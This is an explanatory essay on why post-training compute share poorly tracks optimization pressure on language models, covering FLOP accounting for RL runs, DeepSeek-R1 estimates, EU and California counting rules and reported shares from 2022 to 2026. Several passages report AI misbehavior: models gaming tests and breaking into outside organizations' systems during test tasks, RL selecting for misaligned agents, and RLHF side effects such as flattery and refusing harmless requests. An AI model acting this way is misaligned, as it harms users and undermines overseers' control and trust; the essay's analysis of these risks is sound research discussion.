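# Why post-training compute share is a poor proxy for optimization pressure on language models

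## The argument from a small compute share to weak pressure

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train the network on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token better. This produces a base model. All later training is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks.

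The amount of compute used in post-training is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's behavior. A run can transform one behavior with little compute, or use a lot and leave most behaviors unchanged. Post-training has often used a small part of the total compute, and some people infer from this that it hardly changes how a model behaves. Others infer that it now changes everything, because it uses a much larger part in some recent models. Neither conclusion follows from the compute share alone.

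### What happens in post-training

In *Lecture 1* of an online course on post-training, Lambert shows what post-training changes using the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained version of the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

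The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It keeps pretraining's objective, predicting the next token, but trains the model on chosen examples of good responses.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates one or more rollouts for each prompt. Each rollout is a single response or, for an agent, a whole episode of actions. A scorer gives each rollout a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward ones less probable.

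The two main kinds of RL differ in what scores the rollouts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer, and that model scores the rollouts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the standard recipe of SFT, then a reward model, then RL against the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the final answer is right or whether the code passes its tests.

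RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that the RL stage started with. The penalty uses KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence), which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the starting model's, averaged over the trained model's responses.

### From few operations to a weak push

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on the numbers inside the network. Compute share is post-training FLOP divided by pretraining FLOP. With that, the argument is short:

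1. Post-training uses few FLOP compared with pretraining.
2. FLOP track how hard training pushes on a model.
3. So post-training pushed the model weakly, and the model remains mostly what pretraining made it.

Few people state the argument so directly, but OpenAI's announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) comes close. It introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, and suggested that this training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since a procedure that used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining could teach the model little that was new. This also infers a small effect from a small share, but it is narrower than the argument above because it concerns only new capabilities. The same announcement reported a very large effect on behavior. OpenAI's labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters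 to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

Others have inferred weak pressure from the small quantity of data. *LIMA* (2023) describes a 65-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned on only 1,000 chosen prompts and responses, without RL, and that performed remarkably well. They concluded that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that alignment training teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert recalls that this gave post-training a reputation as "just style transfer". The experiment supports the claim about knowledge fairly well, but it is poor evidence of weak pressure, because a thousand examples were enough to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant.

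The argument also draws on an older analogy. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* maps the stages of language-model training onto this analogy, but acknowledges that with agents, RL may take more than a cherry's share of the compute.

A related but more careful view is that post-training mainly elicits what a model can already do. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call this view common among AI developers and use coding as an example. A base model can write good code but often writes bad code, because much of the code in its pretraining data is bad, and post-training elicits the good code. They regard the evidence as mixed. In one experiment they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in the pretraining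 data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. They expect very large increases in post-training to make models less like their base models. But during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, they did not find that their picture of the assistant as a character selected from pretraining had become a worse predictor of behavior.

Post-training can push a model hard even if it only elicits abilities the model already has. An ability that a model almost never uses is of little value, and drawing it out can change the model's behavior drastically. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025) defends the elicitation view and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvement in two Claude models came from post-training.

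The fullest recent case for the dominance of pretraining rejects compute share as evidence for it. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that RLVR takes perhaps 20% of training compute and allows that it could be over half. Byrnes argues that imitation, which includes SFT as well as pretraining, still accounts for most of what models can do, because an hour of compute spent on RL conveys orders of magnitude less information than an hour spent on imitation. Byrnes does not find this conclusion comforting, because if a comparatively small amount of RLVR already causes obvious misbehavior, the prospect of more is worrying.

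Readers of that essay questioned the step from little information to little importance. One pointed out that a base model stores a vast number of facts that don't matter for safety, such as which pastry a certain Norwegian bakery is known for. Goals and ways of reasoning matter a great deal and might take very little information to specify; the commenter noted that a working RL training script fits in 500 lines of Python. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals too. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat already has something goal-like in it, and once the model can use tools, such continuations can become actions. That seems right, but the commenter's point still holds, because pretraining can give a model the basis for many goals while a small amount of later training determines which of them it acts on.

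Two OpenAI models allow a direct comparison, at least for capabilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index. Much of the gain came from RL. Pretraining loss could not have reflected it because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not depend on the RL stage.

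### The mirror argument

Developers have shifted compute toward post-training since InstructGPT. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining, followed by a massive shift toward RL. At the start of 2025, Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* put post-training at 40% or more of total compute for models like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Anyone who accepts that FLOP track optimization pressure can now argue the opposite, that RL exerts strong pressure on the model's whole character because it uses so many FLOP.

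The forum post *We need to RL less* (2026) blames heavy RL for models that game their tests. It argues that so much optimization pressure on programming and other capabilities leaves "no slack", so an obsession with completing the task displaces the model's values. Its evidence includes incidents in which models broke into outside organizations' computer systems while working on a test task. These serious incidents suggest that the drive to finish had become stronger than the restraints on it, but they don't show that the size of the RL budget was responsible.

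The post's own explanation is based on task difficulty. Developers prefer to train on tasks at the edge of a model's competence, which it usually fails on one attempt but can pass within 64. The post proposes using easier tasks, which the model passes in about four attempts, but this could take more compute. A commenter gave an example with invented rates. Suppose each hard task raises capability ten times as much as an easy one, but raises misalignment a hundred times as much. A developer who trains on ten times as many easy tasks instead would get the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. As the commenter said, nobody knows whether real rates look like this, but if they did, the run that uses more compute would be safer.

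Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, expects "sufficient quantities" of RL to select for misaligned agents when the reward depends on outcomes and the tasks involve influencing the world over long periods. Hubinger had earlier put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20 to 25%. In this account, the quantity of RL matters, but only for that kind of task. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024) pointed out that developers mostly apply pressure toward following instructions and producing correct answers, though the commenter admitted that this doesn't make the result safe. A FLOP count doesn't measure the direction of that pressure.

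### Four things that "pressure" may mean

Optimization pressure is roughly how strongly training shifts the probability of a behavior toward what the objective rewards. People use the phrase for at least four different quantities.

Compute share measures how much effort a developer puts into a training stage, which is some evidence of what the developer values. One reader asked Byrnes why companies would give RL a fifth of their compute if it were so inefficient. Another answered that a company moves compute between stages until the last unit is equally useful in each. Pretraining has steeply diminishing returns (by that commenter's figures, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the remaining reducible error), so a large RL budget can make sense even if pretraining did far more of the total work. The budget therefore reflects how much the last unit of compute improves the abilities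 the company wants to sell, which is weak evidence about the model's honesty or politics.

Information received means how much information the training signal gives the model. In pretraining, the model gets a signal from every token, while in RLVR it may write thousands of tokens and get back a single pass or fail. Byrnes relies on this sense. The amount of information received limits how many independent things the model can learn from a run, but not how much any one of them matters.

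A third quantity is distance moved, the gap between the trained model's probabilities and the base model's. It is measured by KL distance, which depends on the prompts included in the average. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model continued it as a line in a programming notebook's data file, much as a base model would, so post-training seems to have moved it very little on that input. The same researchers found a large shift on another unformatted input. They wrote that a coin flip would decide whether the model got a harmless probability puzzle (heads) or a request for help with mass poisoning (tails), and let the model complete the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave about even odds.

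Change in one trait, such as how much more often the model agrees with the user or passes a certain kind of test, is narrower still. A trait here is any property of responses that somebody can score, whether or not the objective was meant to reward it. Lambert lists longwindedness, flattery and the refusal of harmless requests among the side effects of RLHF. Small shifts can also add up to a large change in a trait. Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes twenty correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will practically never solve it, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve it on about 36% of attempts (0.95 to the twentieth power). If we count only solved problems, training seems to have created a new ability, even though it made the model much more reliable at steps it could already do.

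### Why the link between FLOP and pressure carries the weight

The small-share argument goes from the effort spent on post-training to a conclusion about the model's behavior, either how far it shifted or what traits it has. Only the premise that FLOP track optimization pressure connects the two. The opposite argument, from a large share to strong pressure, needs the same premise. The other premise, that post-training uses few FLOP, may be true of InstructGPT and false of a model from this year. People can check this for each model, but the answer is relevant to behavior only if FLOP track pressure.

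Some simple cases cast doubt on the inference from a small compute share to weak pressure. The learning rate sets how far each training update moves the parameters, so a run with a learning rate of zero uses the same number of FLOP but changes nothing. An RL run in which coin tosses replace the rewards uses about as much compute as the original, but the training no longer has a goal to push toward. The share also depends on the amount of pretraining. If a developer doubles the pretraining of the next model and applies the same post-training, the share halves, but there is no particular reason to expect half the change in behavior.

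The premise is partly true. When a developer continues one recipe on one model, more compute means more updates, and OpenAI reported that o1's performance rose steadily with each multiplication of RL compute. This relation holds within a recipe, on the kind of task the recipe rewards. Both arguments extend it further, on the assumptions that a FLOP of pretraining, SFT or RL exerts about the same pressure, and that this pressure spreads over all of a model's behavior instead of concentrating on a few traits.

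### Two example runs

Two hypothetical training runs with round numbers make the four senses concrete. Each starts from its own copy of the same base model, which has 10 billion parameters and was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens.

In Run A, a small SFT run, the developer trains the model on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each to instill a single behavior, such as ending every answer to a medical question with a fixed warning. Only 1% of users' prompts call for the behavior. On those prompts, the base model shows it 1% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time. For simplicity, Run A leaves the model's responses to the other 99% of prompts unchanged, although real fine-tuning can affect them.

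Run B is large-scale RLVR on math and programming problems. The developer uses 10 million prompts, and the policy generates 16 rollouts of 8,000 tokens for each. A program marks every rollout as pass or fail. Over the run, the share of single attempts that pass rises from 40% to 80%.

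## How a post-training compute total is counted

Engineers usually estimate total FLOP from the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. Most parameters are entries in large matrices, and for each token the network multiplies every entry by a number and adds the result to a sum. A forward pass, which turns text into next-token probabilities, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, because each layer needs one set of derivatives for its own parameters and another for the layer below.

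As a rule of thumb, training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and generating or scoring text takes about 2. Pretraining the example base model took 6 × 10 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Run A's 5,000 examples contain 2.5 million tokens, so training on them takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Run A's compute share is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one part in four million.

### Where the rules of thumb fail

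Both rules leave out attention, the operation that compares each new token with all the tokens before it and uses information from them to predict the next one. The compute that attention needs per token therefore grows with the length of the text. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, attention adds roughly L/(12w) times the FLOP that the rules give, where L is the length of the text in tokens and w is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. A model with 10 billion parameters might have a width of 5,000. Attention would then add about 13% on Run B's 8,000-token rollouts. On rollouts of 80,000 tokens, which an agent can easily produce, it would add 133%, and the rules would miss more than half of the FLOP.

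The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the 6-FLOP rule only for "large" models, which a footnote defines as those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Any language model easily meets that definition, but the comparison should use the model's width instead of its parameter count. In long rollouts, the width may not be much larger than a twelfth of the context.

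The number of preceding tokens at which attention takes as much computation as the parameters depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a form of attention that saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the number at about 5,000 for V3, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only the 37 billion active for a given token contribute to the FLOP count. Using all 671 billion in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 18. This error cancels out of a compute share if it affects pretraining and post-training equally, but it distorts comparisons between models.

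*The DeepSeek Series* describes a finer formula that DeepSeek's researchers used in their scaling work. It replaces 6 × parameters with a direct count of the FLOP each token needs outside the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into numbers), and multiplies that count by the number of tokens.

### One reinforcement-learning step, item by item

Counting the compute for an SFT run essentially means counting the updates. An RL run uses compute in several ways, and developers disagree about which belong in the total.

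Suppose Run B handles 1,000 prompts per step, so its 10 million prompts take 10,000 steps. In each step, the policy generates 16 rollouts per prompt, or 128 million tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating one step's tokens takes 2.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, already 17 times the compute of all of Run A. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, put the usual number of rollouts per question at a few to hundreds.

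The developer may not use all of these rollouts. Many recipes compare each rollout's reward with the average for the same prompt. If all 16 rollouts fail, or all pass, their rewards don't differ, so the policy can't learn from them and the developer may discard the whole group. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, all 16 rollouts fail in 72% of groups, and the developer has to generate about 3.6 groups on average to get a useful one. Harder problems can therefore multiply the FLOP spent on generation without adding any updates. For simplicity, Run B has no discards.

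The next step is scoring. Run B's checking program mostly uses servers without AI chips, and FLOP counts normally leave it out. A reward model uses more compute because it processes every rollout, at 2 FLOP per token for each of its parameters. Some developers use a language model as a judge, with a written list of criteria. If the judge generates reasoning before it gives a score, those tokens also require FLOP.

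Recipes with a KL penalty also need a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, to score every rollout. That adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, adds a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. The critic processes the rollouts and then trains on them, so a critic as large as the policy adds about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with the average reward of each group of rollouts. Patel and AJ expected the leading labs to stay with versions of PPO, so those labs' totals may include a large amount of critic compute that GRPO runs lack.

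Finally, the algorithm updates the policy, which uses 6 FLOP per parameter for each pass over the rollouts. A second pass would use another 6 FLOP per parameter without generating new rollouts.

Run B uses a reference model, no critic and one pass of updates. Over the whole run, its 1.28 trillion rollout tokens cost:

| Item | FLOP per parameter per token | Total FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
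| Generating rollouts | 2 | 2.56 × 10²² | 4.3% |
| Scoring with the reference model | 2 | 2.56 × 10²² | 4.3% |
| Updating the policy | 6 | 7.68 × 10²² | 12.8% |
| Total | 10 | 1.28 × 10²³ | 21.3% |

The compute share is 21%, but a developer who counts only the updates would report 13%. One who divides by total training compute, including post-training, would report 18%. All three figures describe the same run and the same model.

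Changes to the recipe move the share further. A reward model as large as the policy would bring it to 26%, and a critic of that size instead would bring it to 38%. Not all of these extra FLOP increase the optimization pressure on the policy. The reference model is used to keep the policy close to where it started, yet the post-training total includes its FLOP along with those of the updates.

### Why generation takes more time than its FLOP suggest

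Companies pay for chips by the hour, and a FLOP of generation usually takes longer than a FLOP of training. When a model trains on existing text, the chip can process all the tokens at once, so each parameter it fetches from memory is used for thousands of tokens. Generation produces a rollout one token at a time, so the chip fetches the parameters again for every token and spends much of its time waiting for memory. Generating many rollouts in parallel helps, but each one takes up additional memory.

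Rollouts also differ in length, and chips may sit idle while the longest ones finish. Patel and AJ describe further delays with agents, which must wait for an environment such as a web browser to respond to each action.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for pretraining and SFT. For RL, they give 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, which shows how uncertain the figure is.

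Measuring in chip-hours instead of FLOP can make Run B look much larger. Suppose each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 30% utilization, except during generation, when it runs at 5%. Pretraining then takes about 556,000 chip-hours and Run B about 237,000, of which generation takes 142,000. Generation accounts for a fifth of Run B's FLOP but three fifths of its chip-hours. Run B is therefore 43% the size of pretraining in chip-hours, twice the figure in FLOP. A claim that a company uses nearly half as much compute for RL as for pretraining is hard to interpret without knowing which unit the company used.

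### Reconstructing DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with enough detail for outsiders to attempt a count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, put the pretraining of V3, which supplied R1's base model, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). It then estimated the main RL phase, which produced an intermediate model called R1-Zero, by multiplying:

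- 8,000 steps
- 1,024 prompts per step
- 64 rollouts per prompt
- 4,000 tokens per rollout
- 37 billion active parameters
- 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

The product is about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 20% of pretraining. The last factor is 8, compared with 10 for Run B. Epoch counted 4 FLOP for generation, because V3's attention doubles the usual 2, and another 4 for the backward pass. It didn't count a separate forward pass for the update, since it treated the generation pass as that forward pass, and it left out the reference model. Counting both as in Run B would raise the factor to 12 and the total by 50%.

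Epoch said the batch size was its biggest source of uncertainty. It took the numbers of prompts and rollouts per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, and noted that using 512 prompts per step would halve the result. DeepSeek later gave its own figures in chip-hours. *DeepSeek R1*, a summary of the model's training, lists 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. V3's pretraining took 2.66 million hours on the same kind of chip, so post-training used less than 6% as many chip-hours as pretraining.

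These hours rule out Epoch's estimate. At the peak speed that Epoch assumed for the chip, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 101,000 hours allow at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and real runs stay far below the peak. Epoch calculated 23% utilization for V3's pretraining. At that rate, R1-Zero's training would have used about 4% as many FLOP as pretraining. At the 1 to 10% utilization in Denain and Wu's appendix, it would have used between 0.2% and 2%. So the best-known outside estimate of an RL share was probably too high by a factor of at least five, although its method was sound and the developer had been unusually open. R1's abilities were much easier to establish from benchmarks, where Epoch judged its results roughly equal to those of OpenAI's o1.

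R1's training also included an SFT stage on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI guessed 8,000 tokens per example and called the compute negligible. Two passes over this data come to about 0.1% of pretraining compute by the 6-FLOP rule. Epoch took the stage as evidence that limited fine-tuning on worked reasoning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, but about 600,000 of the examples came from a model that had already gone through RL. The 0.1% excludes the compute used to produce that model.

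### Synthetic data, teachers and experiments

Run A shows how much a compute total can depend on where the data came from. Suppose a larger model with 100 billion parameters wrote ten drafts of each example and the developer kept the best one. The drafts contain 25 million tokens and took 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to generate, 33 times as much as training on the chosen ones. Suppose the larger model was also pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, like the example base model. That took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If we include this pretraining, Run A's compute share rises from one part in four million to 1,000%.

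If employees had written the same 5,000 examples by hand, the share would be one part in four million again. The trained model would be identical in every case, since it would have received the same updates from the same text. The larger counts may be useful for working out how much compute it took to develop a capability, but they don't measure how strongly Run A changed the model.

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want compute totals to include the teacher's training, because a developer who omits it can make a capable model look very cheap. They call this the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on outputs from R1. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves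 out the compute for R1.

A post-training compute total can leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. For DeepSeek's V3, this omission may be small. At $2 per chip-hour, the R1 hours that DeepSeek later reported cost about $294,000, or 5% of V3's budget, although V3 may have learned from an earlier version of R1 with a different cost. The omission matters more when the teacher is a much larger model from another company. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. MiniMax's totals don't include the compute used to train Claude.

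Selecting prompts also takes compute. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for the reasoning stage of Qwen3's RL training. Patel and AJ point out that each question had to be as hard as possible but still within the model's ability, and that finding such questions takes a lot of filtering and repeated model runs. They conclude that RL can use data efficiently but compute very inefficiently.

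Failed runs and experiments are the largest disputed item. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on the final training runs of released models, including both pretraining and post-training, with their total spending on compute for research and development. The final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of FLOP is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

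Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this other compute served post-training. Suppose Run B's developer used nine times as many FLOP on experiments as on the final pretraining and RL runs combined, and split the experimental compute equally between the two stages. Including the experiments would raise the compute share from 21% to 88%. The experiments may well have improved the recipe, but they influenced the final model only through what the developer's staff learned from them.

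### Official counting rules

Lawmakers and regulators use compute to decide which models need closer oversight, so they care about the total and how it relates to capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how to count that compute. The Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says the guidelines are not legally binding but guide enforcement, which has included the power to impose fines since August 2026.

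California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for the most advanced models, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) or other material modification by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law doesn't list the parts of an RL run separately. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of the models covered.

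Casper and colleagues propose counting everything that a developer spends on the way to the final system, except for free public resources and work done purely to reduce risks to society. They would require an itemized report that justifies every estimate and exemption. The three approaches differ on several of the disputed items:

| Item | European Commission, for systemic risk | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
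|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, with discards | Counts | Not specified | Counts |
| Training a reward model or critic | Excluded | Not specified | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Not specified | Counts, unless the teacher was already openly available |
| Exploratory research | Excluded if only people learn from it | Not specified | Gray area, to be explained in the report |
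| Fine-tuning purely for safety | Counts | Counts | Exempt |

The exclusion of the compute used to train teacher models seems to be a late change to the European rules. Casper and colleagues listed the draft they were commenting on among the proposals that would count this compute. Under the final guidelines, a developer counts the compute used to generate a teacher's outputs (unless the outputs are public) but not the compute used to train the teacher.

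For Run B, the European rules clearly count the updates and probably count the rollouts too, as private synthetic data, which gives 17% of pretraining. It is less clear whether the reference model counts, because it neither generates data nor updates the policy. Including it brings the figure back to 21%. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower definition that covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which gives 13% on a strict reading.

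The Commission also lets developers report estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That is reasonable for a threshold on total compute, but Run B used less compute than the margin of error on its model's total. A regulator who received only that total could not tell whether Run B had taken place.

Casper and colleagues exempt safety work from the count, which makes sense as an incentive because training a model to refuse criminal requests should not push a developer over a regulatory threshold. But the exemption also excludes some of the training that most directly targets a model's dispositions. If Run A's medical warning counts as protecting the public, the run could be exempt, and its official compute would then be zero.

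The European rules treat compute share as a measure of change in one case, when a company modifies another developer's model. The Commission regards the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission says few modifications currently meet this test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Casper and colleagues warn that modest further development of a highly capable model can substantially change its capabilities, and mention a vetoed California bill that had a separate threshold for such cases.

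Neither Run A nor Run B reaches a third of the original compute, although each greatly changes the behavior it trains. If a company instead continued pretraining the base model on another 3.5 trillion tokens of similar text, it would use 35% of the original compute and pass the test, even if the model's behavior changed little.

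## Compute shares reported from 2022 to 2026

Few developers publish how much compute they use for post-training relative to pretraining. The shares reported since 2022 range from 0.2% to more than 100%, partly because reinforcement learning has grown and partly because developers count different things.

### The era of one or two percent

OpenAI's figure of "less than 2%" for InstructGPT is based on compute figures that Ouyang and colleagues reported in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For the 175-billion-parameter version, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. RL therefore used 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, and SFT used 0.1%. Some of the RL compute went to updates on pretraining text, which were mixed in to keep the model from losing skills it already had.

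Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had an even lower share, at 0.2%. Its technical report lists 5,000 chip-hours for post-training and 2.66 million for pretraining. V3 also learned partly from the outputs of R1, and adding R1's 147,000 chip-hours would raise the share to almost 6%.

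### Growth with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed it learned through RL to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This let developers improve results by using much more post-training compute. Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months if pretraining stayed the same, and the next tenfold increase would make total training compute more than five times as large. Epoch therefore expected the pace to last little more than a year.

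xAI announced in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with RL at the scale of pretraining, and a chart at the launch drew the two amounts of compute as roughly equal. The company gave no FLOP count for either. DeepSeek put the post-training budget of V3.2, released later that year, at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, went further with its programming model Composer 1.5 in early 2026. It reported using more compute for post-training than had been used to pretrain the base model. It also reported scaling RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. If RL made up nearly all of the post-training, Composer 1's post-training share was at least about 5%. This is the cleanest comparison among the published figures because pretraining compute is the same for both models.

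Other companies moved more slowly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% of its pretraining compute on post-training, and that Google had probably spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They thought Google had raised the amount for Gemini 3 but was still behind other labs. The analysts don't show how they arrived at these estimates.

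| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Source of the figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175B (2022) | 1.8% | OpenAI | FLOP for one SFT run and one RL run |
| Typical model before late 2024 | About 1% | Epoch AI's estimate | Final training run only |
| o1 (2024) | 67% or more | Interconnects' estimate | Converted from 40% or more of total compute |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | DeepSeek | Chip-hours, without R1's training |
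| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Under 6% | DeepSeek | Chip-hours, including the creation of fine-tuning data |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate | Compute at launch, not itemized |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 100% | xAI | RL against pretraining, without FLOP figures |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Over 10% | DeepSeek | Post-training budget against pretraining cost |
| Qwen models (early 2026) | About 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate | Post-training compute, not itemized |
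| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Over 100% | Cursor | Post-training compute, without FLOP figures |

The table supports the broad claim that some developers moved from around 1% to around 100% in a few years, but not finer comparisons. InstructGPT's figures are in FLOP, while DeepSeek's figures for V3 and R1 are in chip-hours, which tend to make RL look larger. The estimate for o1 is also hard to reconcile with the much lower figures for R1, which has similar benchmark results.

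### GPT-5 and the size of the denominator

Epoch AI gives no share for GPT-5, but its account shows how a share can rise without any increase in post-training. Epoch concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute on GPT-5's final training run than on GPT-4.5's, the first drop between successive GPT models. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found that post-training gave better returns but didn't yet know how to apply it at GPT-4.5's scale. Larger models make each experiment slower and more expensive, suitable training tasks were scarce, and competitors were ahead at programming, so OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

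Epoch illustrates the savings with hypothetical round figures, in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining. Epoch calls this tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

In this example, post-training rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining cost only because pretraining became cheaper. The developer spends the same amount on post-training as before, though the new techniques may well change the model more per dollar.

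### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining losses, which offer another way to separate pretraining from post-training because they measure the quality of the base model. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI also calls log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a base model gives to each actual next token. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%.

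On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the many techniques used in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a better text predictor. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal that followed, under which developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specified milestone. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI's strongest internal model was at 0.732.

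OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these losses and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

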